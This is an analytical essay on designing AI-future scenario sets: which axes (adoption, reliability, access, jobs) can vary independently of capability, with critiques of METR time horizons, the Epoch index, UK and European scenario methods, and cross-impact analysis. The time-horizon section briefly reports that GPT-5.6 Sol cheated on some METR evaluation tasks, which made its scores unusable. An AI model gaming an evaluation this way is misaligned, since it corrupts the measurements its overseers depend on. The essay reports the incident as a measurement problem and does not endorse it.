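# Scenario design for AI futures: which axes can vary independently of capability growth

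## Scenarios, axes and what is meant by capability

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that is hard to predict. Planners describe several ways things might turn out and check how their plans would fare in each. Governments and research groups now do this for artificial intelligence. Their scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes, and usually also in how widely people use it, who controls it, how safe it is and what happens to jobs. They also differ on whether these other factors can change independently of capability or mostly follow from it.

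In this field, a scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, not necessarily the most likely one. A scenario set is a group of scenarios built together to cover a range of futures. A forecast attaches a date or a probability to an outcome. The Government Office for Science writes that the five scenarios for British policymakers in its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) "are not predictions", and it does not estimate their likelihood. It expects the real future to contain elements of each, or to move from one to another.

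Scenarios and forecasts are judged by different standards. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance every year for ten years, and never sees it happen, has a bad record. Scenarios can't be scored that way. A detailed scenario will almost certainly not come true as written, because every added detail makes it less likely. But a critic can still object that its parts could not all be true together, or that the set of scenarios leaves out a future that mattered.

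Scenario writers sometimes make forecasts too. Daniel Kokotajlo was lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress. In the autumn of 2026, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), he wrote that the intelligence explosion (a rapid run of AI systems improving AI systems) seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. That is a forecast, and it can be judged by the end of 2027. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend using forecasts as raw material for scenarios. They point out that defence planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on the odds. That seems right for deciding what to prepare for at all, but it is less help to someone dividing a fixed budget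 among five scenarios, who will end up weighing probabilities whether or not the scenarios include them.

### Axes

Planners call a factor that is both important and uncertain a critical uncertainty. It becomes an axis when they give it different values in different scenarios. For a café owner deciding whether to sign a ten-year lease, the rent is important but not uncertain, because the lease fixes it. The name of the next mayor is uncertain but will hardly affect coffee sales. Whether the council builds a bypass that takes traffic elsewhere is both important and uncertain, so it could become an axis, with a bypass in some scenarios and none in others.

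Suppose the owner adds a second axis, whether the factory up the road stays open. Two axes with two values each give four futures. But if the factory's lorries need the bypass, and the factory will close without it, then "no bypass, factory open" is impossible, so the two axes are not fully independent. AI scenario sets run the same risk with more axes (the Government Office for Science uses six), and capability is the obvious candidate for an axis that limits the others, as the bypass does here.

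### Capability, reliable performance, adoption and effects

Whether capability drives everything else depends heavily on what the word covers. Here it means what the best available AI systems can do in tests, whether or not anyone uses them for it. In ordinary talk it also takes in what an agent does reliably in real use, how widely people use it, and what follows from that use. (An agent is software in which an AI model takes a series of actions with tools, such as a browser or an accounting system.)

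A hypothetical wholesaler with nine branches uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order, books it and prepares the payment.

In March the laboratory that makes the model releases a new version, which scores 96% on a public test of document reading, up from 90% for the old one. Capability has risen, but nothing has changed at the wholesaler, which is keeping its agent on the old version until the auditors have looked at the new one.

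In June two engineers add a rule that any invoice with new bank details stops and waits for a person. They also make the agent search the ledger for each invoice number before it books anything, so that it no longer pays the same bill twice. The agent's serious errors fall from one in fifty invoices to one in five hundred. Its reliable performance has improved, while the model, the invoices it handles and the clerks have stayed the same.

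In September the finance director extends the agent from one branch to all nine. Adoption jumps, while the model and the software stay the same. The effects don't change yet, because the clerks must recheck everything the agent does and so save no time. Adoption also includes autonomy, meaning how much the agent may do without a signature, and the director has not changed that.

By January orders are falling, and the firm lays off four clerks. In a better year it would have moved them to chasing late payers. The agent works exactly as it did in December and handles the same share of the invoices, but its effect on jobs is different because trade is worse.

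The invented firm shows only that the four can diverge for a few months. Sarma and colleagues make a similar division into capability, deployment and societal transformation. The invoice case suggests splitting deployment further, into how reliable an agent is and how widely it is used, since either can be high while the other is low.

There is good evidence of a gap between test scores and reliable performance. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even the two at the top of its own capability ranking. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the coding agents used inside the company succeeded in October at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.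 Success rates also varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 35% for launching one and 25% for writing code to serve models to users. These are a company's estimates about its own product, and researchers may hand over different tasks as the agents get better. Still, OpenAI has little reason to understate its agents' performance, and a spread from 25% to 79% is hard to reconcile with any single measure of what the agents can do.

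The line between capability and reliable performance is somewhat blurred. To test a model on a long task, testers have to put it in a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory, checks and permissions, so every score partly reflects the engineering of the harness. There is still a difference between a harness that is good enough for a test and one that a finance director would trust to handle payments.

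### The time horizon

AI scenarios often use two measures of capability. One is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It expresses capability as a task length, measured in human working time.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the calculation. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and has skilled people do them to find out how long each takes. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

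p = 1 / (1 + e^(b·log t − a))

The numbers a and b are fitted separately for each model. The chance of success, p, falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p equals one half, where log t = a/b. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. A 50% horizon of 12 hours means that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks of the tested sort that take a skilled person 12 hours. It does not mean that the agent works for 12 hours, and it doesn't directly measure how well the model handles invoices.

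The Government Office for Science, citing METR, says the time horizon rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimate of "at least 16 hours". METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks because only 5 of the 228 took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. METR got three results and endorsed none of them: about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

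On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models lag on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Because the tasks have changed, time horizons from before and after November are not strictly comparable.

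The growth rate of time horizons seems more reliable than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a problem that affects the growth rate too. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI systems, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress through the 2-to-30-minute range therefore looks faster than it is, and some of the rise since March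 2024 falls within that range.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a blunter criticism of what the tasks leave out. Using data from OpenAI and Google on their own agents, he estimated that these reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes and 9 minutes, respectively. Estimates based on METR's measure were more than thirty times longer. Part of that gap comes from how task length is measured. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster, so the same job counts as shorter inside a laboratory. Naam also adjusted the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The difference in programmers' speed still explains at most a factor of ten, which leaves much of the gap unaccounted for. The time horizon is a fair measure of capability, but a scenario author who treats it as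 a measure of reliable performance will put the invoice agent in charge of payments far too early.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Good models eventually get nearly all of them right, and the benchmark can then no longer distinguish between those models. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no useful test in common, but they can be compared through models from the years between.

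Epoch AI's index gives each model one number and each benchmark an S-shaped curve, which shows the expected score for a model at any index value. Epoch explains that when the curve is steep, a small gain in the index takes models from failing the benchmark to nearly full marks, while a shallow curve separates models over a wider range. Epoch calls an index value by itself "an abstract number", but it can be compared with two fixed points. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

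OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 166 on the index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have come out since. The index's main weakness is that it combines skills on which models rank differently. GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics alone, but on software engineering it scores 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. A planner interested in invoice processing might want a third ranking. Small gaps also mean little. In Epoch AI's table of leading models, the 90% intervals for models from 2024 and early 2025 are mostly three to five points wide. If the intervals for newer models are similar, a two-point lead is within the margin of error.

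The two measures show a fairly similar pace of growth. Epoch AI finds the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Together these imply 2.8 doublings a year, or one about every four months. Newsroom America gives the same doubling time for METR's original chart. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had already measured.

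The same progress is a straight line on Epoch's scale and an exponential curve on METR's. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can say which shape is the true one, because no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius. A higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how much better. Fithian's finding is an example of this. Trends can still be useful, but anyone who claims a stall or a leap needs to name the measure they are using.

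With that caveat, four terms describe the paths capability can take. A plateau is a period in which the capability of the best systems hardly rises. Continuation means capability keeps rising at about its recent rate, which would be roughly 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. Acceleration means the rate goes up and stays up, as Epoch AI found it did in April 2024. A discontinuity is a jump far above the earlier trend on the same measure, such as a single new model gaining two years' worth of points at once.

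### What capability leaves open

Most scenario sets begin by choosing among such paths. Suppose a planner in 2026 already knew the index value of the best model of 2030. She would know roughly how that model scores on today's tests, but not whether the wholesaler lets an agent pay its suppliers in 2030 or how many clerks it employs.

Surveyed AI researchers seem to think that capability would leave a lot undecided. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Question wording alone can't explain the 69-year gap, since according to RAND it shifts such answers by ten to fifteen years. But the median date for full automation was 2164 in the survey a year earlier, and a 48-year change in one year makes the estimate weak evidence.

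The Government Office for Science takes the same side for a much shorter period. In two of its five scenarios, AI progress slows by 2030. Adoption stays limited in one of these and job losses are confined to certain sectors, while in the other adoption is significant and job losses are considerable. The office judged both scenarios coherent. A sceptic would answer that, like the café owner's open factory without a bypass, they are possible only on paper. The disagreement is about how much of 2030 would still be open if planners already knew how capable AI will be by then.

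## How scenario exercises choose their axes

A scenario set can show adoption parting from capability only if its authors gave each its own axis. The choice of axes therefore settles part of the argument before anyone has written a scenario. Most exercises go through much the same steps:

1. List the factors that could shape the future in question, often a few dozen.
2. Rank them by importance and by uncertainty.
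3. Choose axes from the factors that rank high on both, and merge or drop the rest.
4. Set end points for each axis, such as "a few firms control the best models" and "anyone can run them".
5. Combine the end points in every possible way.
6. Delete the combinations that make no sense.
7. Write a narrative for each of the handful that remain.

Authors make assumptions about independence at two steps. When they merge two factors into one axis, they assume the factors always move together, and when they delete a combination, they assume its parts cannot occur together. Many real relationships are looser, in that two factors may usually but not always go together, and neither step offers an obvious way to represent this.

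### The two-axis grid

The simplest version uses only two axes. FoAM's *2x2 uncertainty* describes it as part of the approach of GBN (Global Business Network, a scenario consultancy). Planners pick two critical uncertainties from their list of drivers of change and use them as the horizontal and vertical axes. Each of the four quadrants becomes a scenario. *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* says researchers have called this the "standard" approach. It is quick, and people can remember four futures. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* says planners often use it to check whether a policy would hold up in a range of conditions.

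The main weakness of a two-by-two grid is that it can hide a correlation between its axes. Suppose the axes are capability and adoption, and each is as likely to end up high as low. If the two are independent, every cell has a 25% chance. If they end up on the same side four times out of five, the two matching cells (both high or both low) have a 40% chance each and the two mixed cells 10% each, but the grid looks the same. A planner who divides her budget evenly among the cells would then spend half of it on futures with a combined chance of 20%. That might be right if the mixed futures are especially dangerous, but she should know the odds when she decides.

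Ranking drivers by importance probably makes the chosen axes less independent. A guide from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) tells planners to look at how drivers influence one another, and says that drivers with many interdependencies often have a high impact. If so, a group that picks the two highest-impact drivers will tend to pick two that influence each other.

A single axis can also have a correlation built into it. UNDP's example axis for the pace of AI adoption runs from "Rapid, equitable adoption" to "Slow, uneven adoption". It leaves out rapid but uneven adoption, which seems at least as likely as either endpoint.

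Some critics call grids of this kind reductionist by design, and *N-factorial scenarios* responds with a method that allows more than two factors. Planners can then include more of the factors that matter, but each additional two-valued axis doubles the number of combinations, and someone has to decide which to discard.

### Morphological analysis at the Government Office for Science

In morphological analysis, the analyst lists every combination of axis values and deletes the inconsistent ones, usually by checking values in pairs. If two values cannot occur together, the analyst deletes every combination that contains both.

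The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which officials prepared in 2023 around that year's AI Safety Summit, started from 27 uncertainties. The office grouped these into five: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. It wrote two extreme but plausible 2030 outcomes for each. It acknowledged that this was an "unrealistically binary simplification", but needed it to keep the number of combinations manageable.

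Five axes with two ends each give 32 combinations. The office tested each outcome against every outcome on the other axes, 40 pairs in all, and eliminated combinations that looked particularly implausible or incoherent. Ruling out a single pair removes 8 of the 32 combinations, so a few such judgements can eliminate most of them. Thirteen combinations remained. Experts then voted for the ones they found most diverse and interesting, and the office turned five into scenarios. It then restored the detail it had stripped out by scoring each scenario from 1 to 5 on each axis.

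The office also recorded which outcomes its workshop participants found most coherent together. Participants paired high capability with controlled access, because they thought big technology firms were most likely to produce very capable systems and keep control of them. They paired low capability with open access, because they expected smaller developers to catch up. These pairings imply a negative correlation between capability and openness of access, but the two scores have a weak positive correlation of about 0.2 across the five finished scenarios. Both score 5 in "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and 1 in "AI Disappoints".

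The consistency test removes only what seems badly implausible, and the vote favoured variety. That isn't a mistake, but it means a finished set of scenarios can't show whether factors are independent. Authors who select for contrast will pick cases where factors don't move together, however rare those cases are.

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published its new set of scenarios, with six axes. One of two changes that bear directly on independence was to take labour displacement out of adoption and make it a separate axis, to avoid "conflating how widely AI is used with how it affects jobs". Under the old scheme, a future in which nearly everyone uses AI and few people lose work had no distinct position on the axes. The new set includes a scenario close to this, "Augmented Growth". It shares the same broad course of capability as "Transformation Economy", and adoption is substantial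 in both, but AI displaces a large proportion of cognitive workers only in "Transformation Economy". Separating the axes doesn't prove that adoption and jobs are independent, but it makes the assumed differences between them explicit, so readers can dispute them.

The other change merged "constraints", such as shortages of data and computing power, into the capability axis. In 2023 they had shared an axis with ownership and access. The office justified the move by citing "a more direct correlation", though "causation" would be a better word, since a shortage of chips slows the training of better models. The 2023 axis had put constraints at its "controlled access" end, because scarcity favours big firms. Oddly, this paired them with high capability, which the workshops associated with controlled access. In the 2026 set, constraints define the low end of capability.

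Moving the constraints into capability created a problem, though, because scarce computing power limits the use of AI as well as its development. In "Augmented Growth" it is one reason why people stay involved in most tasks, and the office concedes that computing power and energy could hold back widespread use in many futures. A world could have brilliant models but too few chips to run them for everybody, and no axis would show why adoption there is low.

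The end points of the axes also limit which futures a set of scenarios can cover. In the 2026 set, a score of 1 for capability still means systems substantially better than those of 2026, and a score of 1 for adoption still means widespread use. The set therefore has no scenario for a policymaker who wants to know what happens if capability stops rising altogether.

### The Centre for Future Generations' nine parameters

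To build its 2025 scenario set *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about policy, investment or research. It kept the nine that passed an explicit test of "causal independence". Some parameters failed because they were too far upstream. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would matter mostly through its effects on the chip supply and on rivalry between the United States and China. Others, including rapid uptake of AI and job losses, were too far downstream. The British exercise, by contrast, gave jobs an axis.

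Each of the nine parameters is either true or false in 2^9 = 512 possible combinations. The centre looked for pairs and triplets to delete, and it published four rules:

- It deleted an escalating strategic race between the United States and China without automated AI research, meaning AI agents that can speed up AI research at least threefold. It considered this unrealistic.
- It deleted a clear front-runner combined with a narrow US lead over China and no international agreement. It considered these contradictory.
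- It deleted the absence of automated AI research combined with the absence of a reliable method for aligning advanced AI with its developers' goals. Alignment, it argued, is a less critical concern when systems are weaker.
- It deleted powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) without large-scale misuse. It did so to keep the set small, "not because it is unlikely".

The rules about the race and the front-runner exclude combinations as implausible, and on their own would leave 336 of the 512. The rules about alignment and open-weight models bring the number down to 210 by excluding another 126, about a quarter of the total, as not worth a policymaker's time rather than as implausible.

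That does little harm to a reader who wants a few memorable stories, but it misleads one who uses the set to find out which factors can vary separately, because a combination deleted as uninteresting looks just like one deleted as impossible. The alignment rule is the worst case. Taken literally, it leaves no future in which AI research stays unautomated and alignment stays unsolved, so slow progress appears to guarantee a solution. Yet that combination roughly described the world when the centre was writing. The centre could have merged the solved and unsolved versions of this future into one that left alignment open.

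The front-runner rule depends on what counts as a narrow US lead, which the centre defines in two ways. In its table of parameters, the centre defines it as less than one year over the leading Chinese developer, but in explaining the deletion, it defines it as at least one year. The rule makes sense only under the table's definition, because if an American company is more than a year ahead of everyone, the US lead over China cannot be under a year. Under the other definition, both conditions hold whenever the front-runner is American, so the rule deletes an ordinary future. Even the table's definition doesn't account for a Chinese front-runner, which would leave the United States with no lead. The open-weight rule also seems to contain a mistake. The centre says it left out futures without misuse, but the settings it prints are for inadequate guardrails, which is where misuse would occur.

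The rules also weaken the claim of causal independence. If a strategic race needs automated AI research, the race is not independent of it. And the four rules allow 84 combinations in which agents can automate AI research but can't reliably carry out routine multi-step tasks from ordinary jobs. Presumably the centre's staff used their judgement to remove those when they grouped the remaining combinations into about ten narratives. Expert feedback then changed the narratives further. The centre acknowledges this and says its procedure is not meant as a universally replicable method. The 512 combinations helped it search for narratives, but they are poor evidence about which narratives are possible.

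### Cross-impact balance analysis

Deleting a pair of states rules it out completely, but most influences only promote or hinder a state. Cross-impact balance analysis, described in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009), accounts for these weaker influences. Experts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. For a given scenario, the analyst adds up the scores that each state receives from the other factors. The scenario is consistent if, for every factor, no other state has a higher total than the one in the scenario.

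In symbols, let C_ij(a, b) be the score that state a of factor i gives to state b of factor j. A scenario with states z_1, z_2 and so on is consistent if, for every factor j and every alternative state l,

Σ_i C_ij(z_i, z_j) ≥ Σ_i C_ij(z_i, l)

A tie counts as consistent.

The reasoning from the 2023 British workshops is enough to build a small example with three factors: capability, access and use. High capability favours control by a few firms. Controlled access brings more investment and computing power to each model, which favours high capability. Big firms are also better at driving mass adoption, so controlled access favours higher use. The Government Office for Science lists no direct link between capability and use in its summary. The sizes of the scores below are invented.

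| Influence from | Low capability | High capability | Controlled access | Open access | Lower use | Higher use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low capability | | | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| High capability | | | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Controlled access | −1 | +1 | | | −1 | +1 |
| Open access | +1 | −1 | | | +1 | −1 |
| Lower use | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Higher use | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |

A scenario with high capability, open access and higher use fails because access and use are both in their lower-scoring states. High capability gives +2 to controlled access and −2 to open access, while open access gives +1 to lower use and −1 to higher use. A scenario with high capability, controlled access and higher use passes because every factor is in its highest-scoring state.

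The only other scenario of the eight that passes has low capability, open access and lower use. So capability and use always rise and fall together, even though every score between them is zero, because access links them. Weimer-Jehle gives a similar case with five people who influence one another's opinions. Only 2 of the 243 possible combinations are consistent, and in both, two people with no direct influence on each other hold the same view. Asking experts whether capability directly affects adoption is therefore a poor test of whether the two can vary separately.

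The result also depends on one judgement, about whether big firms or cheap models spread a technology faster. If controlled access holds use back because a few firms charge high prices, and cheap open models spread quickly, the four scores from access to use change sign. The correlation then reverses, and the consistent scenarios are high capability with lower use and low capability with higher use. If those four scores are zero instead, four scenarios are consistent and use is independent of capability.

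People can reasonably differ on that judgement. Participants in the 2023 workshops thought controlled access went with higher use. But of the two slow-progress scenarios that the Government Office for Science wrote in 2026, the one with cheap, open models has more adoption.

Larger systems need many such judgements. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses 15 factors with three states each. A computer can check the resulting 14 million or so combinations, but someone has to supply up to 1,890 scores. *Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios* reports that critics of cross-impact methods object to the time this takes, the small pool of experts and the experts' biases. Simulating the experts with AI saves time, but models trained on published opinion may well reproduce its biases. The 2026 study also adds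 uncertainty and shocks to the calculation to test whether the consistent scenarios remain consistent. That test seems essential, given how much depended on one sign in the small example.

Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes a consistent scenario as an equilibrium, in which the states support one another. But a scenario set in 2030 may fall in the middle of an adjustment. If a much better model comes out in 2029, capability could be high in 2030 while most organisations have yet to change how they work. That combination might fail the consistency test and still occur.

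### Sets and single storylines

Some widely read AI scenarios skip the combinations and follow one course of events in detail. For example, *Europe 2031*, by a group of investors, AI researchers and think-tank staff, describes a Europe that fails to secure a competitive position in AI. By 2031 it can become an American protectorate, turn to China or fade into irrelevance.

A critic who writes on Substack as Frederike finds the story compelling and shares its sense of urgency, but objects that its conclusion depends on a chain of assumptions, most of them hidden. The most advanced models must create unprecedented economic value, and there must be no cheap way to catch up with them. Washington and Beijing must ban open models, and others must be able to revoke Europe's access to American models. If each of these four assumptions had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, all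 four would hold about 41% of the time. The chance would be higher if they tended to come true together, so the story's plausibility depends on unstated correlations between them.

The more serious complaint is that *Europe 2031* vividly describes what happens if Europe fails to act on a true premise, but does not consider what happens if it acts on a false one. It calls for 15% of the world's AI computing capacity to be in Europe by 2031. Frederike puts this at 55 gigawatts, compared with about 2 today. Running continuously, that capacity would use more electricity than Germany did in 2024. Including even one future in which open models remain available would force a comparison of the two mistakes.

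In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly against planning for one future. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not account for people without symptoms spreading disease, as they did with COVID-19. A collection of scenarios can be just as narrow if nobody controls what goes into it. Of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's 15 national planning scenarios, 12 were about terrorism. To avoid this, Mengesha and colleagues declare three two-valued axes in advance, such as whether harm is intended, and find a scenario for each of the eight combinations within every class of threat. Where several scenarios fit a combination, they take the most severe. Declaring the axes makes the selection visible, although the choice of axes can still be biased.

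Detailed storylines show how the world reached an end state, which a table of end states for 2030 does not. Some combinations that look plausible in a table stop looking plausible when an author has to explain what happened in 2028. The Centre for Future Generations drafted its own scenarios year by year for much the same reason. Storylines can also suggest which axes to use. The Centre credits one, Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* from 2021, with early hints about which parameters to track, including the availability of computing power and competition between organisations.

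A storyline can also be useful without being likely. Sarma and colleagues argue that planning for harder scenarios often yields tools that work in easier ones. This is true of a trained crisis team or a clear line of authority, but much less so of 53 gigawatts of new data centres, whose chips lose value quickly and which would have few uses if the expected demand never came. A single storyline is a reasonable basis for cheap preparations that would help in many futures. Before anyone spends on the scale of *Europe 2031*, scenario designers should turn its main premises into axes, starting with the ban on open models.

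## What it means for an axis to be independent of capability

A ban on open models makes a useful axis only if governments could either impose it or not at the same level of capability. Planners would then call the ban independent of capability, but they could mean any of four things by that:

- Logical independence: no combination of values contradicts itself.
- Causal independence: changing capability alone leaves the other quantity where it was.
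- Statistical independence: the two quantities do not move together in the data.
- Temporal independence: capability affects the other quantity, but so slowly that within the scenario's horizon either can take most values.

An axis can be independent of capability in one sense but not in another. If ministers ban open models because the models have become alarmingly good, the ban depends causally on capability. The two are still logically independent, because very good open models could exist without a ban. And if such laws take six years to pass, a scenario for 2030 could easily include the models without the ban.

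### Contradictions in the definitions

To test whether two axes are logically independent, a planner checks whether their definitions alone rule out any combination of values. Suppose she defines adoption as the share of office work that agents do well without supervision. High adoption is then impossible if agents are bad at office work. If she instead defines adoption as how widely people use agents, the same combination is possible but unwise, since many firms can buy software that works badly.

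Definitions can also combine two things that should be separate. The Centre for Future Generations has a parameter for economically useful agents, which requires them to reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps and to reach roughly human level on all relevant benchmarks. Agents that meet the benchmark requirement but fail at the office tasks are therefore classed with agents that fail at both. The centre's parameter for automated AI research is better in this respect because it counts the ability even if nobody deploys the agents, so their use can still vary.

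Passing this test shows only that a combination is logically possible. A country could hand its courts to 2022 chatbots without contradicting any definition, but few planners would find that scenario useful.

### Changing capability alone

Adoption, for instance, would be causally independent of capability if it ended up the same whether or not laboratories released much better models tomorrow. Everything else must start out the same in both cases, but other factors must be free to respond after the release. In the small cross-impact example, capability had no direct effect on use but changed it through access, so a planner who held access fixed would wrongly conclude that capability made no difference.

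Hardly any candidate axis passes this test. The Centre for Future Generations left out rapid uptake of AI, which it defined as more than a billion weekly users, because uptake seemed to follow from four other factors: what the systems can do, which developers are in the field, whether guardrails work well enough to ship a product, and how fierce the competition is. Only the first of these is capability. The centre expects developers in an arms race to delay commercial products, which could leave some very capable models with few users.

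Uptake fails the causal test, but it could still differ a lot between two worlds with equally capable models. For scenario design, the size of that difference matters more than whether capability affects uptake at all. An axis that depends on capability and three other factors is still worth including, unless those three factors are already axes in the set.

### Why rising series correlate

A high correlation between an axis and capability doesn't show that the axis depends on capability. Suppose the café owner signed her ten-year lease in 2023, and it raises her rent by 3% a year. Epoch AI's capability index has also risen every year since then, so the correlation between her rent and the index will be close to 1, the maximum, even though the lease fixed every increase in advance. Any two quantities that rise steadily over the same years will be highly correlated, and capability and adoption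 have both been rising.

Statisticians have known about the problem for a century. *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926) compared the death rate with the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and the correlation was 0.95. By the ordinary significance test, the odds against getting such a figure by chance were many millions to one. But that test assumes each year is independent of the others. Marriage customs and death rates change slowly, so the 46 years contained far fewer than 46 separate pieces of evidence.

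Yule also worked through an artificial case with two identical waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Over a full cycle, their correlation is zero. Over a short stretch, both waves look like nearly straight lines, and their correlation is close to +1 or −1. Even when the stretch was a tenth of a cycle, values near those extremes were the most common. Researchers have about four years of data on widely used chatbots, and organisations may take decades to adapt to them, so researchers may also be seeing only a short stretch.

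Two unrelated series can appear related even without steady trends. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated unrelated random walks of 50 steps, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. The usual test should raise a false alarm 5% of the time, but it found a relationship between two walks in 76 of 100 trials. When they tried to explain one walk with five others, the test found a relationship in 96 of 100.

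More data doesn't stop independent random walks from appearing correlated. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (Zhu and Xie, 2026) reports that the correlation between two long, independent random walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49, so values such as 0.6 or −0.7 are common. Distance correlation, which also picks up curved relationships, averaged about 0.5 in the paper's simulations whether the walks had 50 steps or 5,000. A common check, which shuffles the dates of one series, almost always finds a relationship that isn't there when the walks are long enough.

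Comparing changes instead of levels removes much of the spurious correlation. Zhu and Xie found an average distance correlation of only 0.025 between the steps of the same 5,000-step walks. When Granger and Newbold used changes, their false positives for pairs of walks fell from 76 to 8 in 100. Granger and Newbold also cite a study that used the money stock and autonomous expenditure (spending that does not depend on current income) to explain British consumption from 1947 to 1962. The two variables seemed to account for 99% of the variation in levels but none of the variation in changes.

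Asking whether adoption sped up after capability did in April 2024 is more informative than asking whether both have risen. But Granger and Newbold don't present analysing changes as a universal cure, and suggest analysing levels as well. Annual data since 2022 contain only about four changes. A delayed effect is also easy to miss, because adoption may respond years after the models improved.

Comparing firms at a single moment avoids the problem of shared trends. When a laboratory releases a model, thousands of firms can get access to it on the same day. If some put agents in charge of payments within a year and others never do, differences in the model can't be the reason. Large gaps between such firms would show that factors other than capability strongly affect how firms use AI. They would not show that capability is unimportant, since every firm might do more with a better model while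 the gaps stayed the same. Researchers can make a similar comparison with expert forecasts by measuring how much forecasters who agree about capability disagree about jobs.

The absence of a correlation can also be misleading. If each new model makes managers more eager to use agents and auditors more cautious about them, and the two effects cancel out, the use of agents will stay flat even though capability is affecting both groups.

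### A model of slow adjustment

Suppose capability does determine how well organisations can use agents, but only after a delay. Let M be deployment maturity, meaning how ready the software around agents, and the organisations and rules that govern them, are for real work. M runs from 0 to 1. Let M*(C) be the level that capability C would eventually support, and T the adjustment time in years. A simple model is

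M' = (M*(C) − M) / T

where M' is the change in maturity per year. Maturity rises quickly while it is far below M*, and more slowly as the gap closes. If capability jumps once and then stays put, maturity after t years is

M(t) = M* − (M* − M(0)) · e^(−t/T)

Let M start at 0.2, and let the jump raise M* to 0.9. These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate.

| Years after the jump | M if T = 1 year | M if T = 3 years | M if T = 8 years |
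|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

After four years, maturity has almost caught up if T is one year, but has covered only 39% of the distance if T is eight. Over a scenario horizon of H years, the share covered is 1 − e^(−H/T). The test for temporal independence is therefore to estimate T and compare it with the horizon.

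Maturity can't take just any value, even when the adjustment time is long. If T is eight years, maturity in year four is 0.48 with the jump and 0.2 without it, so 0.8 is out of reach either way. Scenario authors can consider a wider range only because they don't know T. If T could be anything from one year to eight, maturity at high capability could be anything from 0.48 to 0.89. The speed of adjustment is therefore a better axis than maturity itself.

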